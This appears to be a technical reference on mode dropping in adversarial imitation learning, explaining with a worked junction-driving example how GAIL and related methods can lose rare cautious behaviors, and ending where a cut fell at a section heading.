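# Mode dropping in adversarial imitation learning and the loss of rare cautious behaviors

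## How adversarial imitation works and what it means to drop a mode

Imitation learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns a behavior from recordings of a demonstrator, or expert, rather than from explicit rules or a score to maximize. The demonstrator can be a person or a program. The survey *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) describes uses that range from robotics and driving to medical treatment decisions and text generation. Training produces a policy, a rule that gives the probability of each action in each situation. A trajectory is one complete run, recorded as a sequence of states and actions.

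Suppose a driver crosses the same kind of junction many times a day. The driver usually slows a little and goes, but occasionally stops at the line for two seconds and looks again before going. The state is the car's position and speed, plus what its sensors detect of the road, and the action is the pressure on the accelerator or brake. A few months of recordings contain thousands of ordinary crossings and a few dozen pauses. An imitator can reproduce the ordinary crossings almost perfectly while never pausing.

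### Behavior cloning

The oldest method, behavior cloning, treats imitation as supervised learning. For each recorded state, training makes the policy more likely to take the action the demonstrator took. The policy does not have to act in the environment during training, so the method needs few resources.

The weakness of behavioral cloning appears once the policy is driving. Kuefler, Morton and colleagues (2017), in *Imitating Driver Behavior with Generative Adversarial Networks*, illustrate the problem, known as compounding errors, with a car on a highway. A small steering error takes the car toward the edge of the road. Human drivers seldom go there, so the recordings contain little about how to get back, the policy's next prediction is worse, and the car may end up off the road. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (2026) proves that a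 policy that acts only on the current state can meet a standard bound on its supervised error and still accumulate an error that grows as 2^H, where H is the number of steps in the run.

Cloning does help preserve rare behavior, because its usual objective is likelihood, the product of the probabilities that the model gives to every recorded example. One near-zero probability sharply lowers the whole product. For this reason, Li and Malik (2018) argue in *On the Implicit Assumptions of GANs* that likelihood training effectively prevents a model from ignoring part of its data. A cloned driver that gave the pause almost no probability would be penalized at every recorded pause, whereas adversarial training does not guarantee such a penalty.

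### Generative adversarial imitation learning

Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, introduced the method now known as GAIL. It borrows from generative adversarial networks (GANs), in which one neural network produces images and another tries to tell them from real ones. In GAIL the policy takes the place of the image generator, and the classifier, or discriminator, compares behavior. Training repeats four steps:

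1. Run the current policy in a simulator and record the state-action pairs.
2. Train the discriminator on these pairs and on the demonstrator's, so that its output D(s, a) estimates the probability that the pair came from the demonstrator.
3. Give each pair from the policy's own runs the reward −log(1 − D(s, a)).
4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, toward actions that bring more reward over the rest of the run, and start again.

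A pair gets a reward of about 0.69 if the discriminator cannot tell whether it came from the demonstrator or the policy (D = 0.5), about 2.30 if it looks clearly like the demonstrator's (D = 0.9), and about 0.11 if D = 0.1. The policy step counts reward over the rest of the run, so an action that leads the car toward the verge loses reward because of where the car ends up. This is how GAIL addresses compounding errors. However, only pairs that the policy has produced receive a reward. If the policy has stopped pausing, its runs contain no pauses, so a high D for pausing has no direct effect on the update.

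The whole procedure looks for a balance point of one expression, which the discriminator pushes up and the policy pushes down:

min over π, max over D:  E_demonstrator[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λH(π)

Here π is the policy, each E is an average over the pairs from the source named in its subscript, and H(π) is the policy's entropy, which measures how random its choices are. The weight λ sets how strongly training favors randomness. Kuefler and colleagues make D high for the demonstrator's pairs, as here, while Ho and Ermon make it high for the imitator's. Replacing D with 1 − D converts one form into the other.

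Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks. On the hardest, a walking humanoid, GAIL matched the demonstrator with every amount of data they tried, while behavior cloning never passed 60 percent of the demonstrator's performance. They set λ to zero on every task but one, so the objective rewarded variety only on that task. The results would not have revealed a loss of variety, because the demonstrations for each task came from a single trained policy and the score was the task's own cost.

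GAIL compares distributions of single state-action pairs. Ho and Ermon call the distribution of pairs that a policy generates its occupancy measure. They rely on an earlier theorem that only one policy acting on the current state alone can have a given occupancy measure. If the demonstrator also acts on the current state alone, matching the pairs recovers the demonstrator's policy exactly. But people often act on a plan or a count they remember, and then the theorem does not guarantee that matching the pairs recovers their policy.

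Suppose the simulator advances in tenths of a second and the driver at the junction always waits at the line for 20 steps, moving off on the last. One in 20 of the state-action pairs recorded at standstill therefore has the action "go". An imitator whose state doesn't include how long it has waited matches the distribution of these pairs exactly if it moves off with probability 1/20 at every step. Its pauses average two seconds, like the driver's, but about 23 percent of them end within the first half second. A discriminator that receives one pair at a time can't detect this difference.

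### Dropping, averaging and splicing

A mode is a distinct way of behaving that appears in the demonstrations, such as going or pausing, or passing a slower car on the left or the right. In *Understanding Multimodality in Generative Behavioral Cloning*, Datres, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026) define modes for a single decision. In state s, the demonstrator's actions fall into finitely many sets C₁(s), …, C_K(s), with a gap between any two of them. A policy represents a mode if it gives that set a probability greater than a chosen threshold τ. This threshold can be too high for rare behavior. If a driver pauses on 2 percent of approaches and τ = 0.05, even a policy that copies the driver exactly does not represent the pause. For rare modes, it makes more sense to compare the policy's probability with the demonstrator's.

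The number of modes also depends on whether one counts them among actions or trajectories. *Behavioral Mode Discovery for Fine-tuning Multimodal Generative Policies* (2026) gives the example of a robot arm with redundant joints, where several different joint movements produce nearly the same motion of the hand. These movements count as several modes among actions but only one among trajectories.

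Mode dropping means that the imitator never, or almost never, produces a mode found in the demonstrations. At the junction, for example, the imitator always goes. The driver might have made any one of these runs, so looking at them individually doesn't reveal that a mode is missing. Li and Malik distinguish precision, the ability to produce plausible samples, from recall, the ability to cover the full diversity of the data. A model that drops modes can still score very well on precision, and Li and Malik complained in 2018 that GAN researchers typically did not measure recall.

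Mode averaging is a different fault, in which the imitator blends two modes into an action no demonstrator would take, such as rolling across the line at walking pace without time to look or enough speed to clear the junction. Datres and colleagues trace it to policies that predict either one best action under squared error or a single bell curve of actions. The best fit to two separated modes is then their mean, which usually belongs to neither. The highway policies of Kuefler and colleagues also output a single bell curve, so adversarial training does not by itself rule out averaging.

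In splicing, the policy combines pieces of different demonstrated modes into a run that no demonstrator would have produced. For example, the car sets off as in an ordinary crossing, then pauses in the middle of the junction. In *InfoGAIL*, which adds an input for selecting a mode to GAIL, Li, Song and Ermon report a similar result in a driving simulator. Their demonstrators passed another car on the left or on the right, but plain GAIL passed on the right and then swung suddenly to the left. They attribute this to the discriminator, which takes single state-action pairs as input, so the policy has to match most of the pairs but not any whole run. Splicing can also occur without a discriminator. *Diffusion Policy* (2023), which introduced robot policies that turn random noise into actions step by step, describes how cloned policies that choose each action independently can draw consecutive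 actions from different modes and jitter between two valid routes.

The literature often uses "mode collapse" for more than one of these failures. *A Review on Generative Adversarial Networks* (2020) uses it to mean that the generator covers a few modes and misses the others, which is dropping. *Generative Adversarial Networks and Adversarial Autoencoders* (2021) gives that meaning and a second one, that the generator produces invalid points between modes. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis apply the term to GAIL and describe a policy that averages over strategies and produces blurry behavior unlike any expert's. Their example is a car that may pass on the left or the right, but in that same task Li and colleagues observed a swerve from one side to the other. The confusion matters for safety because the failures have different remedies and different dangers. An imitator that drops the pause crosses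 the junction as the driver usually does, whereas one that averages or splices does things there that the driver never did.

Mode dropping also occurs outside GAIL. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies, without any discriminator, to turn a T-shaped block through 180 degrees. Clockwise and counterclockwise pushes work equally well, and both were equally common in training because every batch paired each demonstration with its mirror image. All ten training runs still collapsed toward one direction, so rarity cannot explain the dropping. On average, 97.6 percent of a policy's attempts went in its more frequent direction, and eight of the ten policies never used the other direction in 50 attempts. The dominant direction varied between training runs, so neither was inherently easier.

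GAIL updates its policy with reinforcement learning, which also tends to drop modes. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reviews evidence from several domains that learned policies settle on a narrow subset of behaviors even when others earn nearly the same reward. The discriminator is therefore only one possible cause when a GAIL policy loses a mode.

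### Rare situations and rare choices

Cautious behavior here means an action that gives up speed or completion to reduce the chance of harm, such as pausing, yielding, asking or declining. In the occupancy measure, a state-action pair's share of the data is the share of time spent in the state multiplied by the probability of the action in that state. Cautious behavior can therefore be rare either because the state is rare or because the action is unlikely in that state.

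Caution can be rare because the situation that calls for it is rare, or because a driver seldom chooses it in an ordinary situation. Suppose one driver always pauses at the one junction in 50 where a hedge hides the crossing road, and never pauses elsewhere. Another driver meets only open junctions and pauses at one in 50, for no reason that the recordings show. Both pause on 2 percent of approaches. By the definition of Datres and colleagues, there is only one mode at the hedge, so an imitator that drives straight through has failed to learn to pause there. The second driver shows both modes in the same state, so an imitator can drop one of them in the strict sense. Kuefler and colleagues say a driver model must capture this kind of variation, since people may act differently each time they meet the same scene.

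The hedge and the rare choice also call for different tests. For the hedge, an evaluator can put the imitator in front of one and watch. For the rare choice, the evaluator has to repeat the same approach many times. If the demonstrator pauses on 2 percent of approaches, a faithful imitator would still show no pause in 50 approaches about 36 percent of the time, and in 100 approaches about 13 percent of the time. Sample sizes that suit two equally common modes are therefore too small here.

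Where the line between the cases falls can depend on the sensors. Datres and colleagues note that several valid actions can appear for one observation because the observation leaves out some factor the demonstrator responded to. If the recordings omit the hedge, the hedge driver's data look just like the other driver's, and a sensible response to a rare danger looks like a whim. An imitator that drops this response has lost caution where the driver needed it.

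Pauses can also disappear before training begins. *Diffusion Policy* reports that two kinds of cloned robot policy often got stuck in real-world experiments unless the researchers removed idle stretches from the demonstrations, because policies that predict one step at a time easily overfit to pausing. Stopping too much is the opposite problem from losing pauses, but a filter that deletes every near-motionless stretch would also delete hesitation, and no training method could then recover it.

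The rest of this reference is about whether infrequent protective behaviors are the ones most likely to disappear when an adversarial imitator loses modes. The idea seems plausible, but evidence is harder to find because most experiments on mode dropping count things like left and right turns, and few measure caution. Good scores on standard robot simulation benchmarks are also weak evidence that a method keeps rare modes, because Datres and colleagues found little multimodality of any kind in those benchmarks.

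Mode dropping matters for proposals that rely on an imitator being about as safe as the human it copies. Arbital's *Against mimicry* describes the simplest version, a "copycat" agent that predicts what its user would do and does that, and calls it more sensible than it first appears but seriously flawed. Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, are more favorable, and answer six arguments that an advanced supervised learner trained to imitate humans would threaten humanity with extinction. Earlier, in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021) proved an upper bound on how likely one particular imitator is to cause events that would have been unlikely with the demonstrator in charge. That imitator deliberately underestimates the probability of each action and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator for more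 data.

GAIL has no such bound, and the junction example shows why that could matter. Suppose the occasional pauses are the reason the driver has never had a collision. An imitator that drops the pause still behaves like the driver on 98 percent of approaches, but collisions may no longer be very unlikely.

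## What dropping a rare behavior costs the imitator: a worked example

Suppose the driver at the junction pauses on a fraction p = 0.01 of trips, and the recordings don't show why. The imitator never pauses but copies everything else perfectly. Training can correct this omission only if the omission changes the objective being minimized, and in adversarial imitation it changes that objective very little.

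### Four ways to measure the omission

A divergence between two probability distributions is zero when they are identical and positive when they differ. *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (Ke, Choudhury and colleagues, 2019) sorts imitation methods by the divergence each one minimizes. To compare the divergences, we can treat a trip as a single choice between pausing and going. The driver's distribution P gives pausing a probability of 0.01 and going a probability of 0.99, while the imitator's distribution Q gives pausing 0 and going 1.

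| Measure | Definition | Value here | Largest possible value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total variation | largest gap between the probabilities that P and Q give to the same event | 0.01 | 1 |
| Reverse KL | sum of Q ln(Q/P) | −ln(1 − p) ≈ 0.01 | infinite |
| Jensen–Shannon | ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2 | ≈ 0.0035 | ln 2 ≈ 0.693 |
| Forward KL | sum of P ln(P/Q) | infinite | infinite |

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(P‖M) is the sum of P ln(P/M). The last three measures are in nats because they use natural logarithms. For the Jensen–Shannon value, the mixture M assigns probability 0.005 to pausing and 0.995 to going. KL(P‖M) is 0.01 ln 2 + 0.99 ln(0.99/0.995) ≈ 0.0019, and KL(Q‖M) is ln(1/0.995) ≈ 0.0050. Their average is about 0.0035 nats, or half a percent of the maximum.

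Ke and colleagues show that behavior cloning minimizes forward KL and that GAIL, without its entropy term, minimizes Jensen–Shannon. Some relatives of GAIL minimize reverse KL. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2020), in *f-GAIL*, explain that the two KL divergences differ in how they weight discrepancies. Forward KL uses the demonstrator's probability, so a behavior that the imitator never produces still counts. Reverse KL uses the imitator's probability, which is zero for a missing behavior, so the omission adds nothing. The 0.01 in the table comes entirely from the imitator going slightly too often. Ke and colleagues regard this tolerance of missing behaviors as an advantage where blending two modes would cause a crash, an argument discussed in a later section.

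The infinite value for forward KL exaggerates the practical difference, because a cloned network rarely gives any action a probability of exactly zero. If the network pauses on one trip in a million, forward KL is about 0.08 nats, which is still more than 20 times the Jensen–Shannon divergence for an imitator that never pauses.

A total variation of 0.01 means that the best possible discriminator, given one trip at a time with even odds that it came from the driver or the imitator, is right 50.5 percent of the time. An imitator that pauses on 2 percent of trips, twice as often as the driver, also has a total variation of 0.01, although it has dropped nothing. *Comparison of Generative Adversarial Networks Architectures Which Reduce Mode Collapse* (2019) makes the general point that distributions at the same total variation from the data can differ drastically in mode collapse.

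Showing the discriminator several samples together makes the omission easier to detect. *PacGAN* (Lin, Khetan and colleagues, 2017) calls this packing and proves that it penalizes generators with strong mode collapse. In the junction example, a discriminator that receives 25 trips from one source could be right up to 61 percent of the time against the imitator that never pauses, and about 59 percent against the one that pauses twice too often. Lin and colleagues found that packing two or three samples was enough for good results in practice.

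Ordinary GAIL instead compares single state-action pairs. Ke and colleagues prove that a divergence between average state-action distributions can never exceed the same divergence between trajectory distributions. If an ordinary crossing lasts 100 steps and a pause adds 20, pauses make up only 0.2 percent of the driver's pairs. The Jensen–Shannon divergence caused by dropping them falls to about 0.0007 nats.

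Suppose instead that the pause belongs to a rare situation. One percent of trips pass the hedge that hides the crossing road, and the driver always pauses there. An imitator that drives straight through now does something the driver never does. Total variation is still 0.01 per trip, but Jensen–Shannon divergence doubles to 0.0069 nats. Reverse KL becomes infinite, because it penalizes missing behavior only lightly but heavily penalizes behavior the driver never shows.

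### How many demonstrations contain a pause

All these values are for training with access to P itself, but actual training has only a finite set of recordings. The probability that 25 independent trips contain no pause is 0.99^25, or about 0.78. For 240 trips, it is about 0.09. Standard simulated-control tests use numbers of demonstrations in this range, as a later section describes. It takes 299 trips to have a 95 percent chance of recording at least one pause.

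If the recordings contain no pause, an imitator that never pauses matches them exactly. All four divergences between it and the data are then zero, so even forward KL does not penalize the omission. A small sample can also overstate how often pauses occur. If one of the 25 trips includes a pause, the recorded rate is 4 percent, and an imitator that matches the data perfectly will pause four times as often as it should.

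The same arithmetic applies to the hedge if it appears in 1 percent of the demonstrated trips. The arithmetic also assumes that trips are independent. If the driver's pauses cluster, say on a few evenings when the driver is tired, recordings from a handful of days are more likely to miss them all.

### How the reward for pausing fails to reach the policy

With unlimited data, the best discriminator against a fixed policy outputs D = P/(P + Q) for each choice. Arora, Ge and colleagues (2017) restate this formula from the original work on GANs in *Generalization and Equilibrium in Generative Adversarial Nets (GANs)*. Against the imitator that never pauses, D for going is 0.99/1.99, or 0.4975. The reward for going, −ln(1 − D), is therefore 0.688, close to the 0.693 that a perfect imitation would earn. For pausing, D is 1 and the reward is infinite, but the policy never collects it because it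 never pauses.

A policy that still pauses with a small probability q occasionally collects the reward for pausing. The table shows how strong the resulting correction is for a policy whose only adjustable number is its log-odds of pausing. In GAIL, the slope of expected reward with respect to that number is q(1 − q) times the difference between the rewards for pausing and going. In behavior cloning, the slope of the average log-likelihood is p − q.

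| Policy's probability of pausing, q | D for a pause | Reward for a pause | Correction in GAIL | Correction in cloning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.909 | 2.40 | 0.0017 | 0.0090 |
| 0.0001 | 0.990 | 4.62 | 0.00039 | 0.0099 |
| 0.000001 | 0.9999 | 9.21 | 0.0000085 | 0.0100 |

As the policy pauses less often, the reward for each pause grows only logarithmically, while the number of rewarded pauses falls in proportion to q. The correction in GAIL therefore shrinks as the problem gets worse. In cloning it stays near 0.01, because the pauses are in the data whether or not the policy produces any. These corrections are averages. At q = 0.0001, a batch of 100 trips has about a 1 percent chance of containing a pause, so nearly all GAIL updates contain no information about pausing.

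Even a policy that has reached the right frequency can drift away from it. When q equals p, D is 0.5 for both choices and both earn 0.693. Until the discriminator changes, pausing on 1 percent of trips therefore earns the same expected reward as never pausing. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* describes policies settling on a few outcomes when rewards are equal in this way. It lists an entropy bonus, like the λ term in GAIL's objective, as one common countermeasure. In the junction example, however, such a bonus pulls the policy toward pausing on half of all trips, so it has to be small enough not to outweigh the data.

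In practice, training also limits the reward. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis note that −log(1 − D) rises steeply as D approaches 1, which can destabilize the policy, and describe a method that clips such outliers. *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2025), which trains language models, also limits each reward to a fixed interval. With a ceiling of 2, a pause in the second row of the table would earn 2 instead of 4.62. The effect on diversity is unclear, though, because the same paper credits clipping, along with a memory of past outputs and extra discriminator updates, with reducing behavior that resembles mode collapse. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2025) treats the conversion from discriminator output to reward as a design choice that affects learning, and uses a language model to search for better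 conversions.

The example so far assumes an ideal discriminator, but a trained one may not recognize a rare behavior as genuine. *Examining Pathological Bias in a Generative Adversarial Network Discriminator* (2024) studied the discriminator of StyleGAN3, which generates face images, and found that it gave men with long hair systematically lower realness scores than men with short hair. It was also biased against some racial groups, especially Black men. It favored certain colors and brightness levels too, and the training images did not fully explain this. If a driving discriminator had a similar bias against pauses, even a policy that tried them would receive little reward for them.

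A discriminator can also find the right feature without the policy learning from it. *KlaskTron-IL* (2026), a benchmark in which the policy moves a peg to play a ball, trained GAIL and then probed its discriminator. The discriminator's score fell steadily as the peg moved away from the ball, so it had learned to score staying close as expert behavior. The policy still played poorly. The paper suggests that the signal was weak and that the discriminator may have relied on the size of the policy's actions instead. Experts commonly stay near the ball, so this result doesn't test the effect of rarity.

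The hedge gives the policy a clearer signal. The simulator keeps producing hedges whatever the policy does, and each time the policy drives past one without pausing, D and the reward are both near 0, so the error shows even if the policy never pauses. The policy must still try pausing to learn that it is better, but most policies vary their actions early in training, and each pause at a hedge earns more than going. Always pausing at a hedge is also easier to maintain than pausing on one trip in 100. This advantage disappears if the demonstrations contain no hedges, because the discriminator then scores every action at a hedge as unlike the demonstrations and gives no particular reward for pausing. If the simulator never produces a hedge, the policy gets no practice with them.

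### Why the ideal optimum drops nothing

There is a good case that the adversarial objective is not to blame for any of this. Lin and colleagues recall that the original GAN objective reaches its global optimum only when the generated distribution equals the real one. At that optimum the imitator pauses on exactly 1 percent of trips. The same holds in GAIL for the choice at the junction if the entropy weight is zero, and for longer runs if the demonstrator acts only on the current state. A penalty of 0.0035 nats is small, but a perfect optimizer with perfect information would still remove it.

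The objection is correct, so dropping must come from finite data, limited networks or the optimization process. Arora and colleagues prove that a discriminator with n adjustable parameters can't distinguish the real distribution, beyond a small margin ε, from one that only repeats a fixed sample of n/ε² items, up to logarithmic factors. More real examples don't help, because the limit is the discriminator's capacity. A generator can therefore come close to the best attainable score while producing only a small part of the variety in the data.

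The theorem applies to rare and common items alike. In the junction example, a margin of more than 0.01 is enough to hide an imitator that never pauses, but it also hides one that pauses on 2 percent of trips. The imitator's pause rate, q, is likely to settle at zero because the learning signal fades as q approaches zero but not as q rises above p.

### Rewards that favor longer or shorter runs

Waiting takes time, and the usual rewards favor either longer or shorter runs. *Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) points out that −log(1 − D) is never negative. If a run ends when the task is complete, and reward after that counts as zero, every extra step adds reward. The alternative, log D, is never positive, so every extra step lowers the total and the policy gains by finishing early.

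Their example has two states and a goal. The expert moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. A looping policy moves from 1 to 2, back to 1, to 2 again, and then to the goal. The best discriminator against this policy assigns a D of 1/2 to the step from 1 to 2, 2/3 to the step to the goal, and 0 to the step back. Using natural logarithms, the corresponding rewards are 0.69, 1.10 and 0. With a standard discount of 0.99 per step, the total reward is about 1.78 for the expert's route and about 2.44 for the loop. The loop's total is higher even though the discriminator correctly identifies the backward step as one the expert never takes.

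The bias can produce a partly successful policy even when the reward uses no demonstrations. Kostrikov and colleagues replaced the discriminator with a constant output of 0.5 on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and the policy still reached about a third of the expert's score, more than behavior cloning achieved. But on robot-arm tasks where the aim was to finish quickly, the −log(1 − D) reward failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

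The same bias should affect pauses at the junction, although Kostrikov and colleagues did not measure caution. Suppose a run ends when the car clears the junction and D is 0.5 throughout. Twenty extra steps at the line then add almost 14 to the total reward under −log(1 − D), before discounting, and subtract almost 14 under log D. These amounts do not depend on how often the driver paused. The discriminator will eventually respond to too much waiting, but the three-state example shows that its response may not be enough. For cautious acts that end a run, such as an emergency stop or declining a task, the effects are reversed, so −log(1 − D) discourages them and log D encourages them.

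As a correction, Kostrikov and colleagues propose treating the end of a run as a separate state, marked by an extra input, and letting the discriminator learn a reward for it. Ending early then counts as expert behavior only if the experts ended early. With this change, their algorithm learned quickly on the robot-arm tasks. The change removes a bias for or against waiting in general, but a policy that never pauses still receives no reward for pausing.

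### What image generators lose first

Researchers have counted missing content far more often in images than in behavior. The earliest measurements were of overall variety. In *Do GANs actually learn the distribution?*, Arora and Zhang (2017) based a test on the birthday paradox. If a generator has N equally likely outputs, a sample of about √N of them will probably contain a duplicate. They generated faces with GANs trained on more than 200,000 photographs, used software to find the most similar pairs, and checked those by eye. For two of the GANs, batches of about 400 faces contained a near-duplicate at least half the time, which suggests fewer than 160,000 distinct faces. For a third, this took batches of 1,000, which gives an estimate of a million. In a further rough test, variety grew with the size of the discriminator before leveling off, as the theory of Arora and colleagues suggests.

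A generator can have low variety and still keep rare content, so one has to count the rare content to learn whether it disappears. For example, a generator that repeated 160,000 trips drawn at random from the driver's trips would include about 1,600 pauses.

In *Seeing What a GAN Cannot Generate*, Bau, Zhu and colleagues (2019) used software to label every pixel in 10,000 generated and 10,000 real images of a scene, then compared the area that each kind of object covered. A GAN trained on churches produced too few people, cars and fences. It left them out rather than drawing them badly. However, Bau and colleagues compared only the most common kinds of object, and they attribute the omissions to the difficulty of generating those objects. The newer StyleGAN matched bedroom scenes much better than two older GANs, so these omissions were not a fixed property of adversarial training.

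A GAN can also drop a mode just because it is rare. In *Self-Diagnosing GAN*, Lee, Hong and colleagues (2021) trained GANs on handwritten digits, most of them red and a few green. Green digits are no harder to draw than red ones. Yet the standard GAN failed to produce green digits when they made up 1 percent of the data, and produced poor ones at 5 or 10 percent. Packing and three other methods also failed at 1 percent. Only the paper's own method succeeded. It used the discriminator's output to identify underrepresented training images and showed those to the network more often.

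The number of examples may matter as well as their share of the data. In *When Generative Augmentation Hurts* (2026), a GAN's images of pet breeds with 20 training photographs fell into two or three tight clusters outside the range of the real photographs. The pattern was weaker for breeds with 50.

When content differs in both rarity and difficulty, the rarest does not always suffer most. Lee and colleagues also measured seven uncommon attributes in generated celebrity faces:

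| Attribute | Share of training faces | Share of generated faces | Fraction kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bald | 2.2% | 0.68% | 30% |
| Mustache | 4.2% | 0.16% | 4% |
| Gray hair | 4.2% | 2.3% | 54% |
| Pale skin | 4.3% | 0.35% | 8% |
| Double chin | 4.7% | 0.44% | 9% |
| Hat | 4.8% | 2.3% | 48% |
| Eyeglasses | 6.5% | 3.3% | 51% |

The GAN underproduced all seven, but it kept a much larger fraction of bald heads than of mustaches, even though mustaches are almost twice as common in the data. The exact rates are uncertain because they come from automatic classifiers. Their reported accuracy is above 95 percent, but a classifier that never detected a mustache would be about 96 percent accurate on these faces.

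Yu, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Inclusive GAN*, measured how closely StyleGAN2, a successor to StyleGAN, could reproduce real faces with each of 40 attributes. Its error rose as an attribute became rarer and as the faces that shared it became more varied. The error had a rank correlation of 0.75 with the sum of rarity and variety, so we can't tell from this figure which matters more. In another test, StyleGAN2 produced only 940 of 1,000 equally common kinds of image, which shows that a kind doesn't have to be rare to be dropped.

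Later results weaken the link between adversarial training and mode dropping without removing it. *The GAN is dead; long live the GAN!* (Huang, Gokaslan and colleagues, 2025) introduced a simpler GAN with a loss designed to prevent mode dropping. This GAN outperformed StyleGAN2 on several image sets, including one of stacked digits like the set Yu and colleagues used. *CADMA* (2026) compared 11 generators and gave GANs an average coverage score of 0.527. Diffusion models, which turn noise into images step by step, scored 0.708. Models that build images from discrete tokens scored 0.515, slightly below the GANs, even though they also have no discriminator.

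Experiments on compressing diffusion models into faster ones suggest that loss of coverage depends on the choice of divergence. *Visualizing Distribution Coverage in Generative Diffusion Models* (2026) found that a method combining distribution matching with an adversarial term lost coverage, while one that followed the original model's path from noise to image did not. The adversarial term may not have caused the loss. *Diversity-Preserved Distribution Matching Distillation for Fast Visual Synthesis* (2026) attributes lost variety to an objective resembling reverse KL, and reports that adding a discriminator sometimes increased variety, though image quality could drop.

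*Studying Bias in GANs through the Lens of Race* (Maluleke, Thakkar and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest case of a GAN that kept a small group. Annotators judged 4 percent of the faces in a popular training set to be of Black people, and a StyleGAN2 model trained on it produced about the same share. The group disappeared only after truncation, a common technique that improves image quality by keeping outputs closer to the average. At a truncation level of 0.5, the share fell to 0.

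Imitation learning researchers often take a similar step when they switch off the random variation in a policy's actions after training, as Kostrikov and colleagues did for their evaluations. If the policy has learned to pause on exactly 1 percent of trips, it will never pause once it always takes its most probable action.

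## Latent codes that tell the imitator which behavior to produce

A latent code is an extra number or vector that the policy receives along with the state. It allows even a policy that always takes its most probable action to show more than one behavior. At the junction, for example, the car could go when given one code value and pause when given another. Training the policy to match its codes to the behaviors in the demonstrations is hard because the recordings don't label those behaviors.

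### How InfoGAIL attaches behaviors to codes

In InfoGAIL, Li and colleagues assume that the demonstrations come from a mixture of experts. A code c, drawn from a distribution p(c), selects one expert, who then produces the whole run. Their policy π(a | s, c) likewise takes a code that stays fixed for the run. If the code were simply added to GAIL, the policy could earn the same reward by behaving identically under every code, so InfoGAIL also rewards behavior that reveals which code produced it.

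The quantity behind this reward is the mutual information I(c; τ), the amount by which knowing the trajectory τ reduces uncertainty about the code. Computing it exactly requires the true probability of each code given a trajectory, which nobody has. Li and colleagues train another network, the posterior network Q, to estimate that probability, and they maximize a lower bound:

I(c; τ) ≥ E[log Q(c | τ)] + H(c)

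H(c) is the entropy of the code. The gap between the two sides is the average KL divergence from the true probabilities to Q's estimates, so the bound is exact when Q is right. With two equally likely codes, H(c) is ln 2, or 0.69 nats. If Q gives each code a probability of 0.5, the bound is zero. If Q always gives the correct code a probability of 0.9, the bound rises to 0.59 nats.

Processing whole trajectories of camera images would cost too much, so in practice Q takes a single state-action pair, as the discriminator does. With D high for the demonstrator's pairs, the full objective is:

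min over π and Q, max over D:  E_demonstrator[log D(s, a)] + E_π[log(1 − D(s, a))] − λ₁L(π, Q) − λ₂H(π)

L is the lower bound, and λ₁ sets how much it counts. Training repeats these steps:

1. Draw codes from p(c) and run the policy, keeping one code for the whole of each run.
2. Update the discriminator on pairs from these runs and from the demonstrations.
3. Update Q to predict, from each pair in the policy's runs, the code behind it.
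4. Update the policy by reinforcement learning, toward pairs that look like the demonstrator's and from which Q can identify the code.

Q learns only from the policy's own runs. If the policy has stopped pausing, Q gets no examples of pausing, so the extra reward can't bring the pauses back.

### Circles, lanes and overtaking

Li and colleagues first tested InfoGAIL with an agent that moved across an empty plane at constant speed and chose its direction at each step. The unlabeled demonstrations traced three different circle-like paths, and the code had three equally likely values. Behavior cloning drifted off the paths. Plain GAIL drew circles but did not separate the three kinds, while InfoGAIL produced a different circle for each code value. Plain GAIL also received the code as an input, so the difference came from InfoGAIL's reward for using it.

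Li and colleagues then drove a car by hand in TORCS, a racing simulator, and recorded 80 trajectories of 100 frames each. In one task the driver took a turn in the inside or outside lane, and in the other passed a car on the left or right. The code had two equally likely values. By the end of training, each value selected one lane or one side, with a few exceptions.

To measure the separation, Li and colleagues fed the demonstrator's pairs to Q and checked whether the inferred code matched the side on which the driver had passed. It did for 81.9 percent of the pairs in the passing task and for almost all pairs in the turning task. K-means, a standard clustering method, reached 55.4 percent in the passing task, where guessing gives 50. Two classifiers trained with the correct labels reached 85.8 and 90.8 percent, so InfoGAIL came close to them without labels. These figures measure how well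 Q sorts recordings, so they don't show how often the policy passes on each side.

Plain GAIL instead combined the two sides into the swerve described earlier, which Li and colleagues attribute to a discriminator that takes one state-action pair at a time. They say codes can alleviate this by forcing the model to learn separate trajectories. The objective does not quite guarantee that separation. A policy could pass on the right and swing left under one code, and do the reverse under the other. Q could still predict the code from position alone, and the discriminator could flag only the pairs recorded during the swings as unlike the expert's.

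Hausman, Chebotar and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Modal Imitation Learning from Unstructured Demonstrations using Generative Adversarial Nets*, arrived at nearly the same method at the same time through a different derivation. They wanted a policy whose actions vary widely overall but little once the code, which they call the intention, is known. Writing this goal as a difference of two entropies yields the same extra reward, the logarithm of the probability that a network assigns to the correct code. Their demonstrations were shuffled pairs with no record of their order.

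Hausman and colleagues' results show more directly what GAIL drops. In one task, a simulated arm reached for one of several targets. Without the extra reward, the arm reached only one of two targets, and only two of four. With the reward and one code value per target, it reached all of them. They also tried a continuous code, which spares the user from choosing the number of modes, but with four targets the arm reached only two.

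They then trained a two-legged walker on mixed demonstrations of running forward, running backward and jumping. Without the extra reward, the walker only jumped, and a simulated humanoid trained on running forward, running backward and balancing upright only balanced. With the reward, both robots learned all three behaviors, though the humanoid ran backward less well than its demonstrator. In both cases plain GAIL kept a behavior that stays roughly in place, so slow behavior does not always disappear first. Hausman and colleagues did not test why these two behaviors survived. Balancing was also just one of the skills to imitate and did not reduce any danger in this experiment.

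### What a uniform code does to a 1 percent behavior

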